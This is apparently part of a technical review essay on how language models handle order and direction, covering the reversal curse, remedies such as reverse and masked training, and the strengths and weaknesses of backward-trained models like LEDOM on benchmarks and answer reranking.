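*Causal Tongue-Tie* found a similar gap for causation. It used 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In each of eight models, a probe recovered the answer supported by the premises with at least 96.9% accuracy, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. The researchers then took pairs of questions with cause and effect swapped and deleted the component of a Qwen model's internal state that best separated them. This removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions, while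 deleting a random component had almost no effect.

Swapping cause and effect in a question also changes which one the question names first, so the deleted component may have encoded mention order as well as causal direction. Comparing "Does smoking cause cancer?" with "Is cancer caused by smoking?" would help separate the two.

The same problem affects an experiment on connecting words. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) tested how Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences like "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam". Replacing "so" with "yet" reverses the answer. Copying the internal state at "so" or "yet" from one sentence into the other changed the answer only when done in the early or middle layers. At the last word of the prompt, copying took effect from about layer 15 of Llama's 32. The network therefore seems to process the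 connecting word where it occurs and determine the answer about halfway through its layers. But in both versions the first clause states the circumstance and the second states the outcome, so the experiment cannot show whether the network distinguishes a cause from whatever comes first.

The clearest order signal that researchers have found inside a model tracks the order of mention. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 models the whole of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and asked which of two 50-word passages appeared earlier. They traced the models' ability to answer to a single attention head, one of the many units in a transformer that move information between positions. The head's output encodes how far into the text a passage appeared. Removing this signal reduced accuracy by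 10% to 15%, and strengthening it in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%.

This code has little to do with the plot. The researchers identified it using a list of 60,000 random nouns, and the models did about as well when the novel's sentences had been shuffled in blocks of four. Relying on the code was the right strategy because the question was about position in the text. Pink and colleagues leave open whether the code also affects causal reasoning about stories. Researchers could test this by removing it while a model answers questions about the reverse stories of Yamin and colleagues. Fewer mistakes would be direct evidence that the model had been using the order of mention in place of the order of cause.

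## Why can a model recall a fact in one direction and not the other?

A language model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. It comes from the way training changes a model's weights, and it occurs even with facts that involve neither time nor causation. It probably explains why Llama 2 seemed to treat the first-named event as the cause in Joshi and colleagues' experiment. Newer models show the failure less, and some training methods remove it in small experiments. But a model that answers correctly both ways may still have stored the fact twice, once for each direction.

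### The invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it with invented celebrities, whom no model could have read about. They continued training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on short statements about these people. The name came first for 30 of them, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that all kept the same order.

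The researchers also included 30 people whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be turned round. They then tested the one-way facts with new prompts:

| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score of 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

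Given a description, the fine-tuned models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. In 11 of the 12 models, the correct name was slightly less likely on average, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Larger models did no better. Yet models such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in recalling facts from training.

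Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted a question as correct if any of ten attempts was right. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

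This second result is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But Llama 1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why the failure can't be about time or cause

"Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" identifies a person with a description. If A is B, then B is A, and neither precedes or causes the other. So if a model can recall the fact in only one direction, that asymmetry doesn't come from the fact itself.

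For the invented celebrities, the direction of the failure depended on the order of the training text. Models trained on text that put the name before the description couldn't recall the name from the description, and the failure was reversed for models trained on the opposite order.

GPT-4 recalled a parent from the child more easily than the reverse, even though the parent was born first. The likely reason is that people write about Tom Cruise and mention his mother, but seldom write about her.

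### How the link becomes one-way

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains the failure with a very small model that reads one token and predicts the next. In its simplest form, the model is a table of weights. The row for token x contains one weight for every token y that could follow, and a higher weight makes y more probable after x.

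Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, including "Tereshkova" and "cosmonaut", and all its weights start at zero. Each token then has a 25% probability of following any token. One training step on "Tereshkova cosmonaut", with a learning rate of 1, raises the weight from "Tereshkova" to "cosmonaut" by 0.75 and lowers the other three weights from "Tereshkova" by 0.25 each. The probability of "cosmonaut" after "Tereshkova" rises to 48%.

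The row for "cosmonaut" doesn't change, because the model made no prediction from that token. The probability of "Tereshkova" after "cosmonaut" stays at 25% however often the step is repeated. In a longer text, the loss includes a penalty on "Tereshkova", but the model predicts that name from the words before it, which don't include "cosmonaut".

Zhu and colleagues prove a more general version, in which each token is represented by a long list of random numbers instead of a separate row. The model can learn the forward pairs almost perfectly while its loss on a reversed pair stays high, even if training included every other pair in both orders. They prove similar results for a one-layer transformer under further assumptions. A deep network could in principle learn a general rule for reversing facts, but the loss doesn't directly reward applying that rule to a new fact.

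Zhu and colleagues point out that if the loss always strengthened both directions, a model trained on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

The forward model nevertheless contains enough information to answer the reverse question. Suppose it gives Daphne Barrington's description a probability of 0.5 after her name and 0.0001 after each of 29 other names. If all 30 names are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the description is hers is 0.5 / (0.5 + 29 × 0.0001), or 0.994. Scoring the description after each name would therefore identify the right person. But when the model gets only the description, it predicts the name directly, without making this comparison.

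### Recall and recognition in newer models

The reversal curse is milder in newer models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts, including that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The Wikipedia article names the band first, so a direct question asks for the club and a reverse question asks for the band.

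The researchers wanted to separate facts that a model had never stored from facts that it had stored but couldn't recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the second name when given the article up to that name. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. All but one of the 13 models did worse in reverse. These scores don't measure how much models have improved since GPT-4, because the questions were different and many of the facts probably appeared in both orders in the training text.

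The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice questions. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

The results don't require the model to store the fact in both directions, though. A multiple-choice question puts "Oasis" in the prompt, so the model can use the forward link from the band to the club and check whether it matches the question. Scoring a description after each of 30 names uses the same shortcut. The test for whether a fact was stored also checked only the forward link. The study does show that a model can use a fact to answer a reverse question when it doesn't have to generate the name itself.

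Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. This could work the same way, if the model thinks of several bands and checks what it knows about each. Calderon and colleagues argue more generally that reasoning helps models find what they have stored. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't otherwise recall, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

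### Adding reversed text

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the missing order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* trains on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. Reversing the text word by word also reverses names, so the model learns to write "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" and then has to turn this into "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

The researchers measured this with made-up names of different lengths. The training data contained all the forward facts and half of the reversed ones, and the test used the other half:

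| Training | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus text reversed word by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Plus reversed text with names kept whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plus reversed random segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reversing random segments is convenient because it doesn't require a program to find the names. On the invented celebrities, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy from 0% to 99% when the model was given a description and asked for the name, and from 4% to 70% when it was given the name and asked for the description.

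Results were much more modest when the researchers used reversed text to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch and tested it on real celebrities. Its best score at naming a parent's famous child was 3.6%, compared with 0.9% for ordinary training with the same amount of computing. Yin and colleagues also propose their backward model, LEDOM, as a way to avoid the reversal curse.

### Training on many orders

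Researchers can also change what the model has to predict instead of reversing the text. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure. A model can learn the probability of a text in one factorisation order and still predict poorly in another, although under the chain rule the text's total probability should be the same in both.

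Their remedy is to train the model like a masked diffusion model, blanking out a random share of each text, anywhere from none of it to all of it, so that it practises every order. They compared this with other methods on made-up pairs of keys and values:

| Training | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, plus text reversed token by token | 100% | 0% |
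| Blanks at a fixed rate | 21% | 22% |
| Blanks at a varying rate | 100% | 100% |

Hiding a fixed share of the tokens during training works badly. If that share is only 15%, part of a long name usually remains visible, so the model seldom has to recall the whole name. The model also isn't trained to write text when most of it is missing.

Kitouni and colleagues also checked that the model hadn't learned to treat every relation as symmetrical, since "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. They used chains of three names, in which a model that ignored direction would confuse the name before a given name with the name after it. The model trained with varying blanks made no such errors. A left-to-right model trained on reversed text made them 44% of the time when nothing marked the text as reversed, and never when the researchers added markers.

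On real Wikipedia passages, the improvement was again small. Small models trained with varying blanks answered 7.9% of reverse questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for left-to-right models, but they did worse on forward questions (11% against 14%). Kitouni and colleagues think the task is harder to learn because it involves so many different predictions.

### A left-to-right model without reversed facts

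These remedies might suggest that a left-to-right model has to see each fact in reverse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found an exception. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples, using sentences such as these:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
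- The name of Bob is Bob.

None of these sentences gives Bob's name and then asks for Alice's. But after training that included them, the model could name Bob's wife about half the time, compared with almost never after training on the forward fact alone.

The extra sentences seem to work by steering training towards a simple pattern of weights. The possible links between two people can be laid out in a table with four entries: Alice to Alice, Alice to Bob, Bob to Bob and Bob to Alice. Training makes the first three strong. Ma and colleagues prove, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that gradient descent favours weights with a simple structure, and the structure is simpler with the fourth link than without it. The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites.

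The method is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single token but fell to 10% for names of three tokens. The method also failed completely with the more obvious sentence "The name of Alice is Alice". In the version that worked, the model had to predict "Alice" from "Alice's husband", a phrase that refers to Bob. So the exception is closer to ordinary reverse training than it first looks, but it does show that left-to-right prediction can sometimes produce a link the text never states.

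### Why masked diffusion models suffer less

Full-sized masked diffusion models also have a weaker reversal curse than left-to-right models. The usual explanation is that they use context on both sides. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this explanation is incomplete. A masked model trained on "A is B" learns to fill in "___ is B", while the reverse question is "B is ___". The answer to both is A, but B is on the other side of the blank, so learning one task needn't help with the other.

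In a one-layer model, they show how it can help. The amount that B adds to the score for A is the product of two numbers:

α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is how strongly B counts as evidence for A, and α is how much attention the blank gives to B. In most current models, a token's position affects α but not Y. Training a model to fill the blank in "___ is B" with A therefore raises Y(A, B), which the model can also use to fill the blank in "B is ___".

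The model must also attend to B from the other side. Jeon and colleagues prove that its attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average if the internal vectors follow certain bell-curve distributions and B is equally far from the blank in both. They describe these conditions as idealised and say nobody has established them for practical models. They also show that the change in Y from a small training step on the forward task lowers the reverse loss.

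To test the account, they trained one-layer models on pairs such as "d" and "D", always with the small letter first, and asked for the small letter. They varied how the model encodes position. RoPE, the most common method, rotates the vectors that determine attention, while ALiBi only adds an amount that depends on distance. Learned absolute positions change the evidence itself, so the theory predicts that they should transfer worst. These are the results for sequences of ten tokens:

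| Model | Small letter first (trained) | Small letter last (never trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 99.8% | 0% |
| Masked, absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The masked models rank in the order the theory predicts, and because only the position encoding changed, this is good evidence for the theory in small models. In the much larger LLaDA, training on parent–child facts in one order steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the other, though it remained below the forward probability. However, the letter pairs contain no relation to reverse. The theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or what stops it from inferring "Bob likes Alice" from "Alice likes Bob".

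### One fact or two entries?

A model that can recall a fact from A to B and from B to A might have a single representation of the fact or a separate one for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined which was the case in two kinds of model. One was an ordinary masked model, and the other worked from left to right but first received a copy of the text with blanks, as in "___ is B. A is B", so it had to predict A after seeing B.

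Both could answer reverse questions, while models with ordinary left-to-right training scored close to zero. The researchers then repeated the training without ever blanking out A, the source of the fact. They still blanked out B and the words in between:

| Test | Masked model | Left to right with a blanked copy | Either, with A never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
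| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The model therefore has to be trained to predict A, because seeing both sides of a blank is not enough. On the artificial symbols, even that training wasn't enough for the masked model, which succeeded reliably only when the researchers sometimes blanked out both A and B.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states just before they answered. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe found nothing distinctive about the step from a fact to its reverse. In the left-to-right model, this step looked like one to an unrelated fact, and in the masked model, like one to another fact about the same source. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

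The distances alone are weak evidence, because a model that is about to write B should be in a different state from one that is about to write A, even if both answers come from the same stored fact. The comparison used only 20 facts, and a linear probe would miss a nonlinear connection. The ablation is stronger evidence about what training requires, but it doesn't establish how the model stores the result.

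Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, provide a more direct test in two full-sized masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. They changed a fact by editing weights in the early layers, where they had found that these models look facts up. An edit that changed only the forward direction worked on at least 94% of forward prompts. The table shows how often the models then gave the new answer to reverse questions:

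| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Forward and reverse, fitted to many partly blanked versions | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The forward edit made no real difference to reverse recall. It improved the models' judgement of reversed statements, by 8 points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream, presumably because such a statement already contains both names. Calderon and colleagues found the same split between recall and recognition. If the early layers held one entry for both directions, changing it should have changed both answers. But an edit isn't the same as ordinary learning, and a shared representation could exist in layers that Guo and colleagues didn't change.

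This is compatible with the shared evidence in the theory of Jeon and colleagues. Their model shares the link from B to A, which it can use whether B is to the left or the right of the blank. The link from A to B is a separate number, Y(B, A), and training one doesn't raise the other. The forward edit hid only B, so nothing in it would strengthen the link back to A, whereas LLaDA's training in Jeon and colleagues' experiment included predicting A from B.

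Correct answers in both directions are therefore poor evidence that a model has a single representation of a fact. A phrasebook with an English–French half and a French–English half also works in both directions, but correcting a word in one half leaves the other unchanged. Similarly, a model that can infer a wet street from rain and rain from a wet street may have learned two separate links. We could find out by changing one link and checking whether the other changes too.

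## What do models trained backwards do better and worse?

Backward models do about as well as forward ones at telling a real scientific abstract from an altered one, and much worse at writing code or solving word problems. They have also beaten matched forward models on some multiple-choice tests, but those comparisons used different scoring rules for the two kinds of model, which accounts for much of the difference in results.

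### Apple's multiple-choice tests

Zhang and colleagues gave their matched Apple models eleven multiple-choice tests. They scored the forward model by the log-probability it assigned to each answer given the question, divided by the answer's length so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. A backward model reads the end of a text first, so they scored it by the probability it assigned to the question given each answer. If the question is "Who barks?" and the options are "dog" and "cat", the backward model's choice is the animal that makes "Who barks?" more probable.

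The table shows percentage accuracy on eight of the tests. Its 2-billion-parameter models were trained on the DCLM dataset and its 8-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu.

| Test | 2B forward | 2B backward | 8B forward | 8B backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 19.82 | 29.99 | 24.97 | 31.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.83 | 45.29 | 39.15 | 44.96 |
| OpenBookQA | 36.00 | 38.40 | 45.00 | 48.40 |
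| LogiQA | 30.57 | 31.64 | 29.95 | 31.03 |
| MMLU | 31.66 | 31.31 | 38.90 | 37.11 |
| ARC | 54.11 | 43.88 | 68.29 | 56.22 |
| PIQA | 74.43 | 58.05 | 77.80 | 59.14 |
| HellaSwag | 60.87 | 45.89 | 71.60 | 49.22 |

The backward model scored higher than the forward model on the first four tests in all three pairs and lower on the other seven. Some of the leads are small. On LogiQA, the 8-billion-parameter backward model answered about seven more of the 651 questions correctly. The lead is much larger on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The backward model falls furthest behind on HellaSwag, where it has to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

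### Direction or scoring rule?

The forward and backward models differ in both training direction and scoring rule. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) had already found that changing the scoring rule alone can produce much the same pattern of wins and losses in forward models.

The researchers wanted to fix a problem with scoring answers by their probability. A model divides its probability among all the ways of wording an answer, so a good answer in unusual words can score lower than a poor one in common words. For example, after "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although the two explain the closing equally well. When the researchers instead put each explanation first and scored "the bar closed" after it, both got about −12.

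By Bayes' rule, a forward model can also rank answers this way:

P(question | answer) = P(answer | question) × P(question) / P(answer)

P(question) is the same for every option, so ranking by the left-hand side is the same as ranking by P(answer | question) / P(answer). Holtzman and colleagues estimated P(answer) by scoring each answer after a short generic prompt, such as "because" on its own. Compared with the usual length-adjusted score, ranking by this ratio raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.8% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA and from 57.4% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 77.2% to 53.5% on HellaSwag. Many of the wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd whatever comes before them, and dividing by P(answer) removes that clue.

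Apple's backward models gained and lost on the same three tests. An appendix to the Apple paper provides a partial control, in which Zhang and colleagues used Bayes' rule to get the probability of the answer from a backward model. These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter pair trained on FineWeb-Edu:

| Test | Forward, scoring the answer | Backward, scoring the question | Backward, scoring the answer |
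|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 27.96 | 31.49 | 31.49 |
| TruthfulQA | 24.36 | 28.76 | 24.36 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.40 | 44.40 | 37.00 |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.92 | 45.13 | 41.85 |
| PIQA | 74.48 | 57.13 | 70.76 |
| HellaSwag | 60.57 | 42.22 | 33.73 |

With the more similar rule, the backward model keeps only one of its four wins, on LogiQA. Most of its loss on PIQA also disappears, but it does even worse on HellaSwag. The control is imperfect because the researchers divided the backward model's score by the combined length of the question and answer instead of the answer's length alone. They also chose the backward model's main rule from three candidates because it did best on most of these tests, while the forward model had only one rule.

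A full control would have a forward model and a backward model each score both the answer given the question and the question given the answer. Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*. They trained backward models, which they call TRLMs, and also had an ordinary forward model score the question with the answer placed before it. The forward model got most of the benefit of reverse scoring when ranking responses to instructions, finding citations and searching the NF-Corpus document collection. It did not on MS-MARCO, a web search test, so training direction seems to matter for some tasks.

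Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scoring could be part of the explanation, but they favour one based on conditional entropy. They expect the backward model to do better when a question has many plausible answers but each answer fits few questions. Their estimates of conditional entropy matched the test results fairly well, except on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, two of the four tests the backward model won. The estimates are also rough, since they used a single ten-token continuation per question.

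### Multiplication in both directions

To avoid these complications, Zhang and colleagues trained new 2-billion-parameter models only on multiplication. The data contained nearly every product of two numbers of up to four digits, about 100 million equations, with the numbers zero-padded to fixed lengths. They wrote the equations as m × n = p for one pair of models and as p = m × n for another, and held back 1,000 equations for a four-option test. One question was 1928 × 0082, and the options were the right answer, 00158096, and three numbers that each had one wrong digit.

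| Equation as written | Predicts the product from the factors | Predicts the factors from the product |
|---|---|---|
| m × n = p | Forward model: 99.8% | Backward model: 59.7% |
| p = m × n | Backward model: 100% | Forward model: 97.8% |

In both cases, the model that gets the factors first and has to work out the product does better. This is the forward model when the product is at the end of the equation, and the backward model when it is at the beginning.

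Predicting factors is harder partly because several pairs can give the same product. On average, the product leaves 1.49 nats of uncertainty about the factors, while the factors fully determine the product. But this uncertainty alone wouldn't cause mistakes on the test. A perfect backward model would give 1928 × 0082 some probability after the right product and none after a wrong one, so it would always choose correctly. Giving the backward model the second factor as well as the product left only a division, with no uncertainty, but its accuracy rose only to 60.9%, so the computation itself must be part of the difficulty.

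The two lower scores, 59.7% and 97.8%, are far apart even though both models predict factors from a product, probably because the wrong options differ. When the product comes last, the wrong options are products with a changed digit. About three quarters of them aren't the product of any two numbers in the data, so they never appeared in training, and the model seems to treat them like the nearest real product. After a wrong product, the backward model still wrote the original first factor 30.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% after the right one. When the product comes first, the wrong options are ordinary pairs of factors that appeared in training with their own products.

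### BrainBench

Researchers can use the same scoring rule for models trained in either direction if they score a whole text instead of one part given another. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* did this with the GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience papers, either as written or reversed letter by letter. The test, BrainBench, pairs each of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version in which experts changed the result, for example from "decreases" to "increases". The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

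The backward models were slightly more accurate than the forward ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three model sizes, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between directions. The largest models in both directions did better than a group of 171 neuroscientists. The missing start marker and the retrained tokenizer spoil the study's comparison of perplexities, but they matter less for accuracy because each model only has to rank two versions of the same abstract.

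The backward models had higher perplexity on these abstracts, so a model can be worse at predicting text and still be as good at spotting a false result. Training direction also had little effect on which abstracts were difficult. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.69 between models, but only 0.13 between forward models and the human experts and 0.05 between backward models and the experts.

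### LEDOM's test results

On tests that require a model to write its answers, the differences are much larger. Yin and colleagues compared LEDOM with its matched forward models. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | 2B forward | 2B LEDOM | 7B forward | 7B LEDOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 2.96 | 1.74 | 16.83 | 1.74 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 8.54 | 2.44 | 13.41 | 1.22 |
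| TriviaQA | 40.22 | 19.82 | 57.28 | 39.06 |
| NQ-Open (search questions) | 11.55 | 5.57 | 19.25 | 14.27 |
| HellaSwag | 57.37 | 54.45 | 67.06 | 62.41 |
| WinoGrande | 55.17 | 53.28 | 58.33 | 53.04 |
| MMLU | 24.40 | 23.55 | 29.26 | 24.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.00 | 24.80 | 25.20 | 22.40 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 59.69 | 61.35 | 65.69 | 37.77 |

LEDOM beats the forward model on OpenBookQA and BoolQ at the smaller size, which Yin and colleagues take as a sign that it understands meaning about as well as a forward model. Neither win is good evidence for that. OpenBookQA has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and all four models score close to that. On BoolQ, Holtzman and colleagues found that a model that always gives the same answer scores either 62.2% or 37.8%, depending on the answer. The small LEDOM scores just below 62.2%, and the large one scores almost exactly 37.8%.

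HellaSwag is more informative. LEDOM, with 7 billion parameters, trails its forward counterpart by about 5 points, versus 22 for Apple's 8-billion-parameter backward model. Yin and colleagues chose between options by perplexity, which presumably gave LEDOM credit for recognising an odd ending. If so, LEDOM's smaller gap is further evidence that Apple's large gap came mostly from the scoring rule, although the two projects also used different data.

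On GSM8K, the backward model LEDOM had to write its solutions from the end. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. LEDOM started with the last line of the solution, which says that Janet makes 16 dollars a day. It then wrote the line above it, in which she sells 8 eggs and 8 × 2 = 16, and after that an even earlier line that gets the price of $2 by subtracting 1 from 3. LEDOM wrote the total of 16 before any of the steps, and the 8 eggs fit that total, but Janet actually sells 9.

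Even within a line, a backward model writes the result before the sum. Apple's backward model did perfectly when the equation was written to suit it, so LEDOM's poor score doesn't show that it is bad at arithmetic in general. A fairer test would train and prompt LEDOM with solutions written last step first and result before sum, so it could work from the numbers in the question to the answer. Code has a similar problem, because a backward model has to use variables and functions before writing the lines that define them.

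### Inferring a backstory from an outcome

Yin and colleagues argue that backward training makes a model good at abductive reasoning, inferring a likely explanation from something observed. They gave LEDOM the sentence "That is why Mike gave up his job and started his own business." It wrote a preceding passage in which Mike works his way through college and takes a good job at a bank, but doesn't want to make it his career.

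LEDOM also wrote word problems to fit given solutions. From a calculation that ends in 3 × 7 = 21 eggs, it produced a question about a cat that eats three eggs a day. *PTP* (2026) describes training a backward model specifically to reconstruct the prompt behind a given response.

The stories are coherent, but the researchers picked the examples by hand. They don't report how often such attempts fail, or how well the forward model does when asked directly why Mike gave up his job. Ordinary prediction of earlier text would also be enough to produce these stories. "That is why" nearly always follows a reason, so a model that has learned what usually comes before these words will write one.

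A backward model does not always go from effect to cause, since a sentence can put the cause last. If LEDOM had learned specifically to reason from effects to causes, it should do better than a forward model on questions about causes whether the text puts the cause first or last, but nobody has tested this.

A forward model can also reason backwards while writing from left to right. For instance, it can write a proof by contradiction, which starts by assuming the opposite of what it sets out to prove. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) identifies 171 problems in three mathematics collections that are quicker to solve by working from the conclusion to the conditions, and describes how to train language models to do so. Working backwards changes the order of the steps in the argument, but the words within each step can stay in their normal order.

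### A mirror-image reversal curse

Yin and colleagues also say that LEDOM resolves the reversal curse. Their evidence is one example, in which LEDOM was given "is the author of Harry Potter" and supplied "J.K. Rowling" in front of it. They call this "natural resolution" of the curse in one version of their abstract and "structural handling" in another.

A backward model learns from "J.K. Rowling is the author of Harry Potter" by reading the book's title first and then predicting the author. It should have trouble with the opposite task, which is easy for a forward model. This is because a backward model is equivalent to a forward model of reversed text, so it should have the reversal curse in the opposite direction. Suppose the only sentence about Daphne Barrington in its training data is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model has then been trained to predict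 her name from the film, but not the film from her name. One could test this by ending a sentence with her name, as in "___ was directed by Daphne Barrington", and seeing whether the model can fill in the film.

An experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues with masked models supports the same conclusion. They trained a model on statements of the form "A > B" in which B was always visible, so the model used B to predict the other tokens but never had to predict B. When they hid B in the same statements, the model got it right 0% of the time. A backward model learns to predict B, but only from the text after it, so it gets no practice at predicting B from A.

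LEDOM's low trivia scores may be better explained by the unusual format, in which it has to write the answer in front of the question, than by this mirror-image curse. Yin and colleagues attribute the scores to the fact that texts usually name a thing before describing it, as in "Paris is the capital of France". But a backward model that has read this sentence has practised producing "Paris" from "the capital of France", as a trivia question would require, so the example counts against their explanation.

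### Backward text as extra practice

Some backward training can also help a model that will only be used forwards. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model over and over on the same 75 million tokens, far less text than a model of that size would normally get. With ordinary training, its loss on new text fell to 4.015 nats, then rose as the model memorised the data. When the researchers reversed a random half of the samples and marked each sample's direction, the lowest loss for forward prediction was 3.910 nats.

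Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones worked even better, lowering the minimum to 3.841. The benefit of reversed text therefore seems to come mainly from variety, which makes the samples harder to memorise. The model need not have learned anything that only backward prediction can teach.

### Choosing answers by reverse probability

The most practical use of a backward model so far is to choose among answers that a forward model has written. A forward model can favour bland answers that would suit almost any question. The backward model corrects for this by measuring how well the answer predicts the question. Yin and colleagues call their version Reverse Reward and combine the two probabilities like this:

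score = P(answer | question)^(1 − λ) × P(question | answer)^λ

The number λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the backward model counts. If both models were perfect, Bayes' rule would turn this into P(answer | question) / P(answer)^λ, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every answer. An answer loses points for being probable whatever the question is. Here is an example with invented probabilities for the question "Why is the street wet?", with λ = 0.5:

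| Answer | P(answer given question) | P(answer) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure." | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| "A pipe burst overnight." | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |

The forward model alone would rank "I'm not sure" first, while the combined score ranks the burst pipe first. With λ = 1, the score ranks answers the same way as the correction Holtzman and colleagues used. A separate backward model is still useful because P(answer) is hard to estimate from a forward model and two imperfect models make different mistakes.

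Yerram and colleagues used reverse probabilities to rank responses on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges answers to everyday instructions. This improved results by up to 5% compared with ranking by the forward model's own probabilities.

Yin and colleagues applied Reverse Reward to mathematics, after training LEDOM on another 100,000 worked solutions. The table shows the accuracy of each forward model's single most likely solution, found one token at a time, and then its accuracy when Reverse Reward chose among several:

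| Forward model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 81.8 → 84.1 | 42.0 → 43.6 | 10.0 → 13.3 | 12.5 → 27.5 |
| QwenMath | 95.6 → 96.1 | 78.0 → 80.8 | 16.7 → 23.3 | 55.0 → 57.5 |
| OpenMath2 | 89.8 → 91.0 | 64.0 → 65.0 | 10.0 → 16.7 | 40.0 → 40.0 |

The largest gains are on the smallest tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a rise from 16.7% to 23.3% means two more correct answers. DeepSeekMath's gain of 15 points on AMC 2023 is six problems out of 40, and picking one of its solutions at random already scored 18.6%. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Reverse Reward chose among 4 solutions or 64.

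The comparisons don't show how much the backward model contributed. Reverse Reward includes the forward model's probability, but Yin and colleagues don't report the accuracy of ranking by that probability alone, or of taking the most common answer. They also offer a proof that the method penalises invented reasoning, but it assumes what needs to be shown, that a wrong solution makes the question less probable than a right one does.

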